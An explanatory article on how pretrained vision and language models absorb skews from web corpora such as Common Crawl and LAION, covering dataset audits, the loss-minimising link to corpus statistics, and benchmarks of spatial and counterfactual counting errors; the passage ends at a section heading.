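# How pretrained AI models absorb bias from unfiltered web data

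## What is dataset bias, and what is in the web data that models learn from?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset shows and either how the world is or what the dataset's users need. It matters for most current AI models because developers train them on enormous quantities of web text and images, gathered with little human selection. Models learn the patterns in this material, and training has no built-in way to separate the true or useful ones from the rest. Some of these patterns are harmless, such as dogs usually being on the ground. Others favour well-known companies, or tie jobs, crimes or character traits to particular groups of people.

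### From a web page to a product

Suppose a dog-walking business puts a photograph of a golden retriever on its website. In the page's code, next to the picture's address, the owner types "golden retriever on the grass". This is alt text, a short description that screen-reading software speaks aloud for blind visitors and that browsers display when the picture fails to load. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, copies the page. Later, another program extracts the picture's address and the alt text from the copy and stores them together as an image-caption pair. Hundreds of millions of these pairs make up a training corpus, the collection from which a model learns.

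A developer now trains a model on the corpus. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the standard example of a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until each picture scores as close to its own caption and far from the captions of other pictures. The single golden retriever picture changes those numbers by almost nothing, but a hundred thousand pictures of dogs on grass change them a good deal. This long first stage is called pretraining. For today's leading models, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. People can reuse the resulting pretrained model for purposes its makers never had in mind.

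A company that writes software for animal shelters might fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it a little further, on a few thousand labelled photographs of strays. The company then builds the model into an app that sorts incoming photographs by breed, and the app is a downstream system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The dog walker's page has a very small effect on how the app scores a dog, even though nobody at the shelter has seen the page.

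### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call a sample biased when it differs systematically from what it samples. In everyday speech, and in most public argument about AI, a bias is an unfair pattern, usually one that puts some group of people at a disadvantage. People often switch between these senses, but data can be biased in one sense without being biased in the other. (Engineers also call some of a model's internal numbers "biases", an unrelated use of the word.)

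A pattern in web data can misrepresent the world, lead to unfair treatment, do both, or do neither. Photo-sharing sites hold far more sunsets than overcast afternoons, so a model trained on them gets a skewed sample of skies, but this treats nobody unfairly. If nine out of ten nurses in a corpus are women, and that is the true share in the country, the sample is accurate, but a hiring tool that marks down male applicants because of it treats them unfairly. Pornographic sites that attach the word "Latina" to explicit pictures are both skewed and unfair, because they overstate how often the word relates to sex and demean the women it describes. Dogs in photographs mostly stand, sit or lie on the ground because that is what dogs do. This pattern is neither skewed nor unfair, though a model that has learned it too firmly may make mistakes on a picture of a dog in mid-air.

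The broad definition of dataset bias covers both the sunset and the nurse examples, since a corpus can match the world and still fall short of what its users need. The two problems need different remedies. Better sampling would fix the sunset problem, but it wouldn't help the male nurse, because his problem starts with how the tool uses accurate information.

### Making a corpus from the web

Much of the web data that models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that has been copying web pages since 2011 and lets anyone download the copies. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and that 3 to 5 billion more are added every month.

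Developers seldom train on this material as it stands, so "unfiltered" is a matter of degree. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. That text still supplied 60% of the training mixture, and a separate web collection, two sets of books and English Wikipedia made up most of the rest. A corpus can therefore lose nearly all of its raw material to automatic filters and still be unfiltered in the sense that matters here, because no person has looked at more than a small fraction of what is left.

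Image datasets are built in a similar way. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries. It took at most 20,000 pairs per query and ended up with about 400 million. OpenAI never released the collection. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set out to give the public a substitute of the same size.

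They went through Common Crawl's files and extracted every image tag that had alt text. They dropped pairs with a caption under five characters or an image file under 5 kilobytes, and they removed duplicates by comparing addresses and captions. Then they ran CLIP itself over what remained. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers *u* and a caption into a list of the same length *v*, and the cosine similarity of the two,

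cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

measures how nearly they point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples.

These steps test whether a caption fits its picture, but they do little to check what either contains. The team did use CLIP to screen out illegal material, but it only tagged images that CLIP judged "not safe for work" (NSFW), under 1% by its estimate, so that users could remove them. An explicit photograph with an accurate, obscene caption would pass all the other tests.

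LAION, the group behind the project, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with LAION-5B. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the collection began with 50 billion pairs before the CLIP match test and ended with 5.85 billion. A model that had already learned from the web therefore removed nearly nine pairs in ten, and any tendencies it had picked up affected which pairs it kept. DataComp, a comparable collection, adds classifiers that discard explicit images and text.

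### How skew gets in

Web data is skewed first by who writes the text and who takes the photographs. Most people never publish a captioned picture. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, cite earlier surveys in which even reputable, busy websites had alt text for only about half of their images, and in which only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets had any. They also point to sites that fill in alt text with poor text to try to rank higher in search results. Shops have a motive to do this that people posting holiday pictures lack, so commercial captions are probably over-represented.

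Since 2022, language models have written some of the text on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the known error rates of the detection software. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of dog walkers and hair salons, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. It was also lower on government and university domains than on commercial ones. These are shares of pages, not words, in the archive before any developer filters it. Even so, new models now learn partly from the output of older ones, including whatever habits those models had.

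Web data also depends on what people choose to show. They photograph weddings and products more than queues and laundry, and these choices also determine who appears in the pictures and in what role. What people leave unsaid matters as much. A dog walker captioning a photo may name the breed but has no reason to add that the dog has four legs. Researchers call this gap between what is common and what people mention "reporting bias". It affects text more than photographs, because a photograph of the dog shows its legs even if nobody mentions them.

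The collection software also skews the data. Filters that keep only captions in a chosen language remove whole populations of writers, and a minimum image size favours sites that post large pictures. Site owners can also use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) traced its use across the web sources of three open text corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all the text and at least 25% of the text from the most important sites. If well-maintained sites restrict access faster than the rest, a crawler that obeys these restrictions will collect a worse sample each year.

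### Audits of hateful content in LAION

LAION published its data, so outsiders could examine it. The first audit came within weeks of the 2021 release. Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into the project's search page and got pornography for "Asian", "Indian", "aunty" and "big", among others. But the search page ran on CLIP, so the problem might have been in the search rather than the data. To check the data directly, they pulled every pair whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" or "nun", and counted how many had at least one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or web address.

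| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Share with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages describe only three words, not LAION-400M as a whole, though people sometimes quote them that way. The team picked the words because the search page had kept returning explicit images for them. The method is also crude, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, since a plain letter match for "hot" would flag any address containing "photo". LAION's own tag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 flagged "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues take that as evidence that the tag was unreliable, but some of the disagreement could equally come from false alarms in the word list. For "Latina", the tag rated more than 60% of the flagged pairs as uncertain or worse, which makes the finding for that word harder to dismiss.

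In a later, larger audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bigger dataset also contains a higher proportion of hateful text. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. They drew 100,000 random captions from each of the 32 files in the smaller dataset and the 128 files in the larger one, 16 million in all. They then ran the captions through Pysentimiento, an open-source program that estimates separate probabilities that a sentence is hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. They flagged a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

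The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The paper's headline figure is a relative increase of nearly 12%, which is cautious because it compares the low end of the estimate for the larger collection with the high end for the smaller one. The central estimates give a rise of about 15%. In absolute terms, the increase is roughly one extra bad caption in every 2,000. Because LAION-2B-en is so large, its 0.344% failure rate represents about eight million captions.

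The evidence that size caused the rise is weaker than the paper's title suggests. LAION had loosened the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection, and Birhane and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, along with the crawl having moved on to lower-quality parts of the web. Because the two collections differ in both size and filter, comparing them cannot show which caused the rise. The detector, Pysentimiento, is another weak point. Birhane and colleagues knew of no study of how it handles different varieties of English, and other hate-speech classifiers have wrongly flagged African-American English at a higher rate.

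*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, tested whether LAION's NSFW score, which depends on the image alone, would also catch bad captions. About 6% of captions were probably hateful among pairs with an unsafe image, compared with 0.24% among pairs with a safe image. Dropping the unsafe images therefore helps, but it leaves behind captions such as text about sexual violence against women under an inoffensive picture. The paper also cites a finding that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, some 700 million pairs, are duplicates, which gives their content extra weight in training.

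Text corpora have the same problem. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found explicit and abusive material in Common Crawl even after filtering. They estimated the share of hate speech at between 4% and 5.2%, but this figure isn't comparable with the LAION ones because a web page contains much more text that could trigger a detector than a caption does.

### What outsiders know about current corpora

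Development teams now often use sophisticated filters to reduce harmful content, remove duplicates and improve the representation of different topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well this filtering works.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures. Five of these concern the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, the subject areas it covers, whether any outsider can inspect it, and whether it is described well enough for someone to rebuild it. Companies averaged 15% on these five. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none of them, while IBM met all five. Companies averaged 31% on disclosures about how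 they acquired the data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose, but IBM's score suggests that companies can still choose to do so.

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the EU began enforcing this duty on 2 August 2026. OpenAI told reporters it is complying, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin listed 39 summaries in its tally, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and judged about 20 to be missing. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and in *GPAI Training Transparency* it complains of vague and incomplete entries.

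Even a full summary would provide only some of the information needed to assess bias. In the official template, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes it, providers give general information about themselves and the model, list their data sources, and explain how they handled copyright limits and illegal content. A reader could learn from this that a model had trained on crawled web pages, but an auditor would need the captions to repeat the count that Birhane and colleagues made for "Latina".

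## How does a pattern in the data become a tendency of the model?

A training objective is a formula that compares a model's predictions with the corpus and produces a number called the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Through this process, a model can learn to associate nurses with women or dogs with standing on the ground without anyone writing a rule. Language models train by predicting the next word, and CLIP trains by matching captions to images. For both objectives, researchers have derived the predictions that would give the lowest possible loss, and they are statistics of the training corpus.

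### Next-word prediction

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The units are actually tokens, which can be pieces of words, but the argument is the same.) The loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.9 for that word gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

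The same opening can continue in several ways. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of "The United", which "States" might follow in one document and "Kingdom" in another. No fixed prediction can be right every time, so the goal is to find the set of probabilities with the lowest average loss.

Take an invented corpus in which "the nurse said that" appears 100 times, followed 80 times by "she" and 20 times by "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, the average loss is

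*L*(*q*) = −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

An even split gives an average loss of 0.69. Raising *q* to 0.95 still gives 0.64, because the loss on the 20 sentences with "he" becomes so large. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when *q* is 0.8, which is the share in the corpus.

The same thing happens with any mix of continuations, because the average loss always splits into two parts:

average loss = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*).

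Here *p* stands for the frequencies in the corpus and *q* for the model's probabilities. The first part is the unpredictability of the text itself, which *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) calls the entropy of the dataset. Training cannot reduce it. The second part measures the gap between the model and the corpus, and is zero only when they match. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the same result for a simplified recommendation system. The loss is lowest when the probability the system gives an item after a particular history equals the share of cases in which the item followed that history in the data, so the best probabilities depend only on the counts.

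Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, describe what this match looks like inside a model. The model converts the opening into a list of numbers *h*, holds another list *w* for each word, and multiplies the two to get the word's score. At the lowest loss, the scores of "she" and "he" differ by the logarithm of their frequency ratio:

(*w*<sub>she</sub> − *w*<sub>he</sub>) · *h* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

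Zhao and colleagues checked their predictions on a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. They trained it on simplified stories with a 104-word vocabulary until its loss was close to the minimum.

In real corpora, most long openings appear only once, so a model has to rely on shorter stretches of text and on similar words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) measured how well such simple patterns explain models' predictions. The study tested 1,418 snapshots of language models from different stages of training on sentences absent from the training data. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the words around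 it. Early in training, the predictions followed the frequencies of single words most closely, and later they followed those of longer and longer sequences.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built prediction rules from counts of short sequences in the training data. The rules' top choice for the next word matched the model's 79% of the time on a collection of simple stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These counts therefore describe a large part of what these models do, but not all of it.

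### Caption matching

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, not by predicting the next word. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a model to produce each caption word for word, but it learned slowly, partly because the text people write next to pictures varies so much. They switched to an easier task, in which the model gets a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and has to pick out the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

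The model's score for image *i* and caption *k* is their cosine similarity divided by a scaling number, which the model also learns. If *s*(*i*, *k*) is this score, the loss for image *i* is

−ln [ exp *s*(*i*, *i*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp *s*(*i*, *k*) ].

This is −ln *q* again, except that *q* is now the probability given to the true caption.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, had already worked out the ideal score for this kind of loss. Suppose that one caption in the batch belongs to the image and the others are random draws from the corpus. A caption that often goes with this sort of image is a good candidate. But a caption that is common everywhere, such as "photo", could easily be in the batch by chance, which makes it a weaker candidate. Bayes' rule combines the two considerations into a ratio, *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*),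 where *x* is the image and *y* the caption. The loss is lowest when exp *s* is proportional to this ratio, however many random captions there are. In logarithms, the ideal score is a constant plus

PMI(*x*, *y*) = ln [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ].

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It is zero when the two rates are equal, positive when the things occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates the proof for CLIP's loss, which covers both matching images to text and matching text to images.

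The idea is older than CLIP. Levy and Goldberg (*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, 2014) studied word2vec, a program that gives every word a list of numbers by learning which words occur near each other. They showed that if the lists are long enough, the ideal dot product of a word's list and a neighbouring word's list equals the two words' PMI minus ln *k*, where *k* is the number of random neighbours the program uses for each real one.

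### An example with nurses

In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 image-caption pairs, every image shows either one woman or one man. The word "nurse" appears in 200 captions, and 160 of those are on pictures of women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the corpus | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Images with "nurse" in the caption | 160 | 40 |
| Number expected if unrelated | 80 | 120 |
| Actual number divided by expected | 2 | 1/3 |
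| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | −1.10 |

For women, the calculation is ln [0.016 / (0.02 × 0.4)] = ln 2. If nothing else in the pictures mattered, an ideal CLIP would score "nurse" 1.79 points higher for a woman than for a man, a factor of six. Women outnumber men among the nurses by only four to one, but the factor is larger because the score compares women's share of the nurses with their share of the whole corpus, where they are a minority.

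The ideal CLIP score therefore depends on pictures that have nothing to do with nursing. If someone added 10,000 pictures of male footballers, the PMI of "nurse" would rise to 1.39 for women and fall to −1.39 for men. If women made up 80% of all the images, as they do of the nurses, both values would be zero. A language model trained on captions with the same split among nurses would still assign women a probability of 80% in all these cases.

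### An example with a blurred dog

The same kind of arithmetic applies when a model has to decide what a picture shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the dogs in a corpus are on the ground and 5% are on a table. A new picture of a dog is so blurred that the surface is hard to make out, but a blur like this is five times as likely to come from a table as from the ground. Bayes' rule gives

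*P*(ground | picture) = (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) = 0.95 / 1.20 ≈ 79%.

So "ground" is the best guess, although the visible evidence points to a table. Out of 120 blurred pictures like this one, 95 would show a dog on the ground and 25 a dog on a table. Going by the blur alone would get 25 right. A model that always answers "ground" gets 95 right, but it gets every dog on a table wrong.

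This prior expectation helps as long as new pictures resemble the corpus. Pictures from a dog grooming salon differ because groomers work at tables. If half of the salon's pictures show a dog on a table, the same blur has an 83% probability of being a table, and a model that still answers "ground" will usually be wrong.

When the picture is clear, the prior should hardly matter. Evidence stronger than 19 to one makes "table" the best guess, and evidence of 1,000 to one makes it 98% certain. This calculation alone therefore does not explain why models tested on altered images sometimes give the usual answer when the exception is clearly visible.

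The dog calculation describes models that estimate the probability of an answer given the picture, such as captioning models. An ideal CLIP comparing "a dog on the ground" with "a dog on a table" would instead divide out how common each caption is and favour the table by five to one. If it compared only the words "ground" and "table", the dog in the picture would again count in favour of "ground" if dogs are on the ground more often than other subjects are.

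Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested how the things shown alongside an object affect a CLIP model's ability to recognize it. They calculated the PMI of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M and generated 200,000 images, each intended to show a familiar object together with something else. The model, which had trained on the same captions, had to name the object. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Qu and Xie acknowledge that some of this gap may come from the image generator, which had also learned from existing images and may have drawn the unusual pairings badly.

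CLIP can also handle pairings it has never seen. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of objects that were absent from the pretraining corpus and found that they could predict performance from how often each individual object appeared. The two results are compatible because CLIP can learn individual objects well enough to recombine them, while an object can still be harder to recognise when it appears with something unusual.

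### Associations through a third concept

A model can associate two concepts that never occur together in its corpus. Suppose "midwife" never appears near "she" or "her". Midwives and nurses both work shifts, examine patients and write notes, so "midwife" and "nurse" appear in similar sentences. A model can reduce its loss on all these sentences by giving the two words similar lists of numbers. Some of what it has learned about nurses, including the link with "she", then carries over to midwives.

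Limited space makes this sharing hard to avoid. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. A full table of every word against every possible neighbour would have about 36 billion cells, but their largest model had only about 380 million numbers, too few to store each pairing separately. Levy and Goldberg also show that errors on frequent pairs count more in training than errors on rare ones, so when the model has to compromise, it fits the rare pairs less accurately. A word like "midwife" is therefore likely to end up closer to the pattern of more common related words than the sentences containing it would justify.

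Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that words in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers. Zhao and colleagues later proved something close to this for next-word prediction. In a large enough model with enough training, if the same set of words can follow two openings, the lists for those openings come to point in the same direction, even if the words follow each opening with different frequencies. A separate component of the scores preserves the frequencies, so an ideal model could treat "the nurse said that" and "the surgeon said that" as closely related and still give "she" a different probability after each. A model with less space or less training might make those two probabilities more similar than they should be.

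These links also affect how a model responds to a text. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT, an early language model from Google, had to fill the gap in "I want to become a ...". Putting the word "airplane" before the sentence made "pilot" more likely, while an unrelated word such as "table" did not have the same effect. A hobby or a postcode could work in the same way. If a CV lists netball, a model could make predictions that fit a woman better, even if the CV doesn't mention the applicant's sex. Deleting every sentence that directly links a group to a trait may therefore not remove the association.

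### Facts, stereotypes and advertisements

A corpus might contain the sentences "Water freezes at zero degrees", "The nurse said that she was tired" and "Our shoes are the most comfortable you can buy". The loss on each word is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave that word. This formula does not depend on whether the sentence is true, fair or paid for. But a false claim repeated on 1,000 pages has 1,000 times the weight of a correction on one page, unless the developer removes the copies.

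A model can still learn to distinguish kinds of text if this improves its predictions. Advertisements and consumer tests use different vocabulary, so a language model can learn to predict praise in advertisements and complaints in consumer tests. Facts may also have some advantage over advertising, because independent writers agree about the freezing point of water, whereas rival shoe companies contradict each other. This advantage is smaller if one company publishes far more than its rivals. Agreement between writers doesn't help at all with a stereotype that most of them share, because its frequency in the data doesn't distinguish it from a widely known fact. CLIP has even less context to use, since its text input is a short caption without the rest of the page.

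### What the ideal leaves out

The results on corpus frequencies and PMI describe a model with the lowest possible loss, which real training doesn't reach. Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons for this in CLIP. Training improves the model in small steps and can settle on a solution that isn't the best, and a single similarity between two lists of numbers is too simple to represent every pattern of PMI. For example, a pair that never occurs in the corpus has a PMI of minus infinity, but no CLIP score can fall below −100 because Radford and colleagues capped the scaling number.

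Neural networks also do more than store counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers on artificial languages in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the few before it. The transformers struggled when the probabilities were arbitrary, but they learned well and beat count-based methods when the probabilities followed from shared features of the symbols. If this carries over to real text, a model should pick up a stereotype shared by dozens of occupations more easily than an oddity specific to one.

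The path that training takes can affect what a model learns, although the order of the data doesn't matter in the ideal account, because the average loss over a corpus is the same in any order. Han and colleagues study a simplified model of attention, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier items to draw on. They show that frequent items gain strength faster early in training and can then end up with more influence than their share of the data. This result assumes that later training does not fully undo the early advantage. They also find an exact match with the corpus under ideal training, so whether real models copy a skew or exaggerate it has to be measured.

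Michaelov and colleagues provide some evidence that chance has only a small effect on what a model learns. They trained models of three designs, using six random seeds for each, and after the first 80 steps the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another. An average over tens of thousands of words could still hide larger differences for rare words, including the names of small groups.

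Companies rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They train it further on smaller sets of examples and on ratings of its answers, and this training has its own objectives and skews. Frequencies in the web corpus therefore help predict how the model behaves at the end of pretraining, but the chatbot people use may behave quite differently.

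## Why do models expect a dog to be on the ground?

A model "expects" a dog to be on the ground if it gives this arrangement a high probability before taking much account of the details of a particular picture. This is one of many associations between objects, places and parts that have nothing to do with social groups. Mugs usually stand on tables, lemons are usually yellow and chickens nearly always have two legs. A model that has learned these regularities will be right about most photographs whether or not it uses the details of the picture. To find out whether it does, researchers need pictures in which the usual answer is wrong, and the web supplies few of them.

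People photograph dogs under tables far more often than on top of them, so Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) put a dog on a table and took their own picture for *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. The test set they made, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in 205 groups of four. Within a group, the objects, lighting and camera position stay almost the same and only the arrangement changes. In about half of the photographs, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, two objects stand on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind or beside the other.

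The model chooses between four captions that differ only in the preposition, such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table". Each position appears equally often, so a model that always picks the usual one scores 25%, the same as guessing. The 18 models scored between 24% and 48%, while people got every photograph right in a sample of 100. OpenAI's larger CLIP model scored 26%. The highest scorer was a version of BLIP, another vision-language model, that its developers had fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures. That version comes close to human accuracy on a standard set of such questions.

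These scores are too low to show that the models assumed the usual arrangement. Some models picked the same one or two prepositions for every photograph, and others seemed to pick at random. Kamath and colleagues also tried subtracting each caption's average score over a large set of other pictures, which should cancel out a general preference for "on" or "under", but this barely helped. Most of the models had not learned what these prepositions look like in a picture. However, when the team recoloured 25 of the objects red, yellow, green or blue, the four CLIP-type models they tested chose the right colour every time.

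### What captions leave out

One reason is reporting bias, meaning that captions seldom mention where things are. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) searched the English captions of LAION-2B for phrases such as "left of" and found spatial wording in 0.3% of them. Many of these were false matches, such as "right of way". After checking a sample of 100 by hand, the researchers estimated that only about 0.1% of captions describe a position that is visible in the picture. By comparison, 3.2% of captions contain the word "black".

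The 2026 paper explains the gap using pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Someone who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" adds a detail that nobody asked for and makes it sound important. People mention a poster above a bed but rarely a bed under a poster. The same habit affects ordinary text, where "people murder" is more common than "people breathe".

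CLIP's training does little to correct this. A training batch may include several breeds of dog, so the model benefits from learning what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But as the 2023 paper points out, a batch will almost never contain two captions that differ only in saying "on" or "under". The model can therefore match nearly every caption to its picture while ignoring where things are.

Models must then learn to associate dogs with the ground mostly from images rather than captions. A photograph captioned "golden retriever" still shows grass or floorboards, and training links everything in the picture to the caption. If grass often appears in pictures of dogs, the model comes to treat it as evidence for "dog", even if no caption mentions it. This would explain how a model can strongly associate dogs with the ground and still fail to choose between "on" and "under".

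More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a public counterpart to CLIP, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion LAION pairs. Larger models and more data steadily improved recognition of ordinary objects, but not scores on the furniture half of What'sUp. The smallest design scored 31%, and the four larger ones scored between 26% and 28%. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, so the omission isn't specific to English.

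Asking people for the missing information works better. The team paid annotators to describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Correct spatial wording appeared in 8% of captions when the instruction didn't mention position, and in 14% to 21% when the instructions asked for it. The effect on negation was much larger, with the share of captions describing something as absent rising from 2% to 52%.

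To check whether such captions would improve a model, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Raising the share of counting examples from 7% to 39% lifted the model's score modestly, from 50.7% to 54.4%. Because the experiment tested counting, it is only indirect evidence about position.

Later models show more clearly that the skill can be learned, and a dog on a table is no longer a hard case for good ones. On the furniture photographs, the open model Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 98.5%. Molmo, whose developers had asked annotators to describe positions, scored 87.6%. The share of spatial captions can't fully explain these results, because LLaVA-1.5 trained on proportionally more of them than Molmo did and scored 62% at best. Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects, and the developers of the top-scoring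 models haven't published their training data, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

A model that can recognise an unusual arrangement may still give the usual answer when it has a strong expectation. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with counterfactual images, in which one familiar feature is wrong. They used image generators and drawing software to add a fifth leg to a puma, a third leg to a chicken and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. People then checked the images and threw out the unclear ones. The models were asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

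The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all among the best available in early 2025. Every model identified the subject and gave the right number on all 66 unaltered pictures. On the test set, their average accuracy was 17.05%.

| Type of picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
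| Car and shoe logos with changed elements | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The reported overall average slightly overstates how well the models did. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and half of the illusions are unaltered. The models scored 23.7% on the altered illusions alone, and using that figure lowers the overall average to about 13%.

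Across the seven types, 75.7% of the answers were the familiar one, such as four legs for the puma. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned their patterns from the web, but the models still often gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding cells. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

The surroundings matter for familiar subjects too. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. But the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so many answers changed from the expected number to a different wrong number. Expectation caused much of the failure, but the models were also poor at counting.

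Some of the pictures contain details that are hard for anyone to count. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a logo on a photographed car can be tiny. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. The perfect scores on the unaltered pictures don't show whether models can count these details, because a model can give the right number of stripes on the American flag from memory.

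### Counting with small numbers

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by keeping most of the numbers small. It has 554 pairs of generated pictures, covering 379 subjects from insects to houses. Each pair has a normal version and one that differs in a single feature, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Models chose between four possible numbers.

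The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual probably did a little worse, but the task is clearly easy for people, since each of them saw the picture for only a few seconds.

The models gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. If they had merely been bad at counting, their errors would have been spread more evenly over the wrong options. The multiple-choice format didn't cause the result, since accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8% when models had to supply the number themselves.

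When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, models wrongly gave the familiar number about two-thirds of the time, compared with between 22% and 36% of the time when they added a part. Accuracy was also much lower for bugs (20%) than for houses (82%). One possible reason is that insects have a fixed number of legs, which people often write down, whereas houses vary.

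### Where the familiar answer comes from

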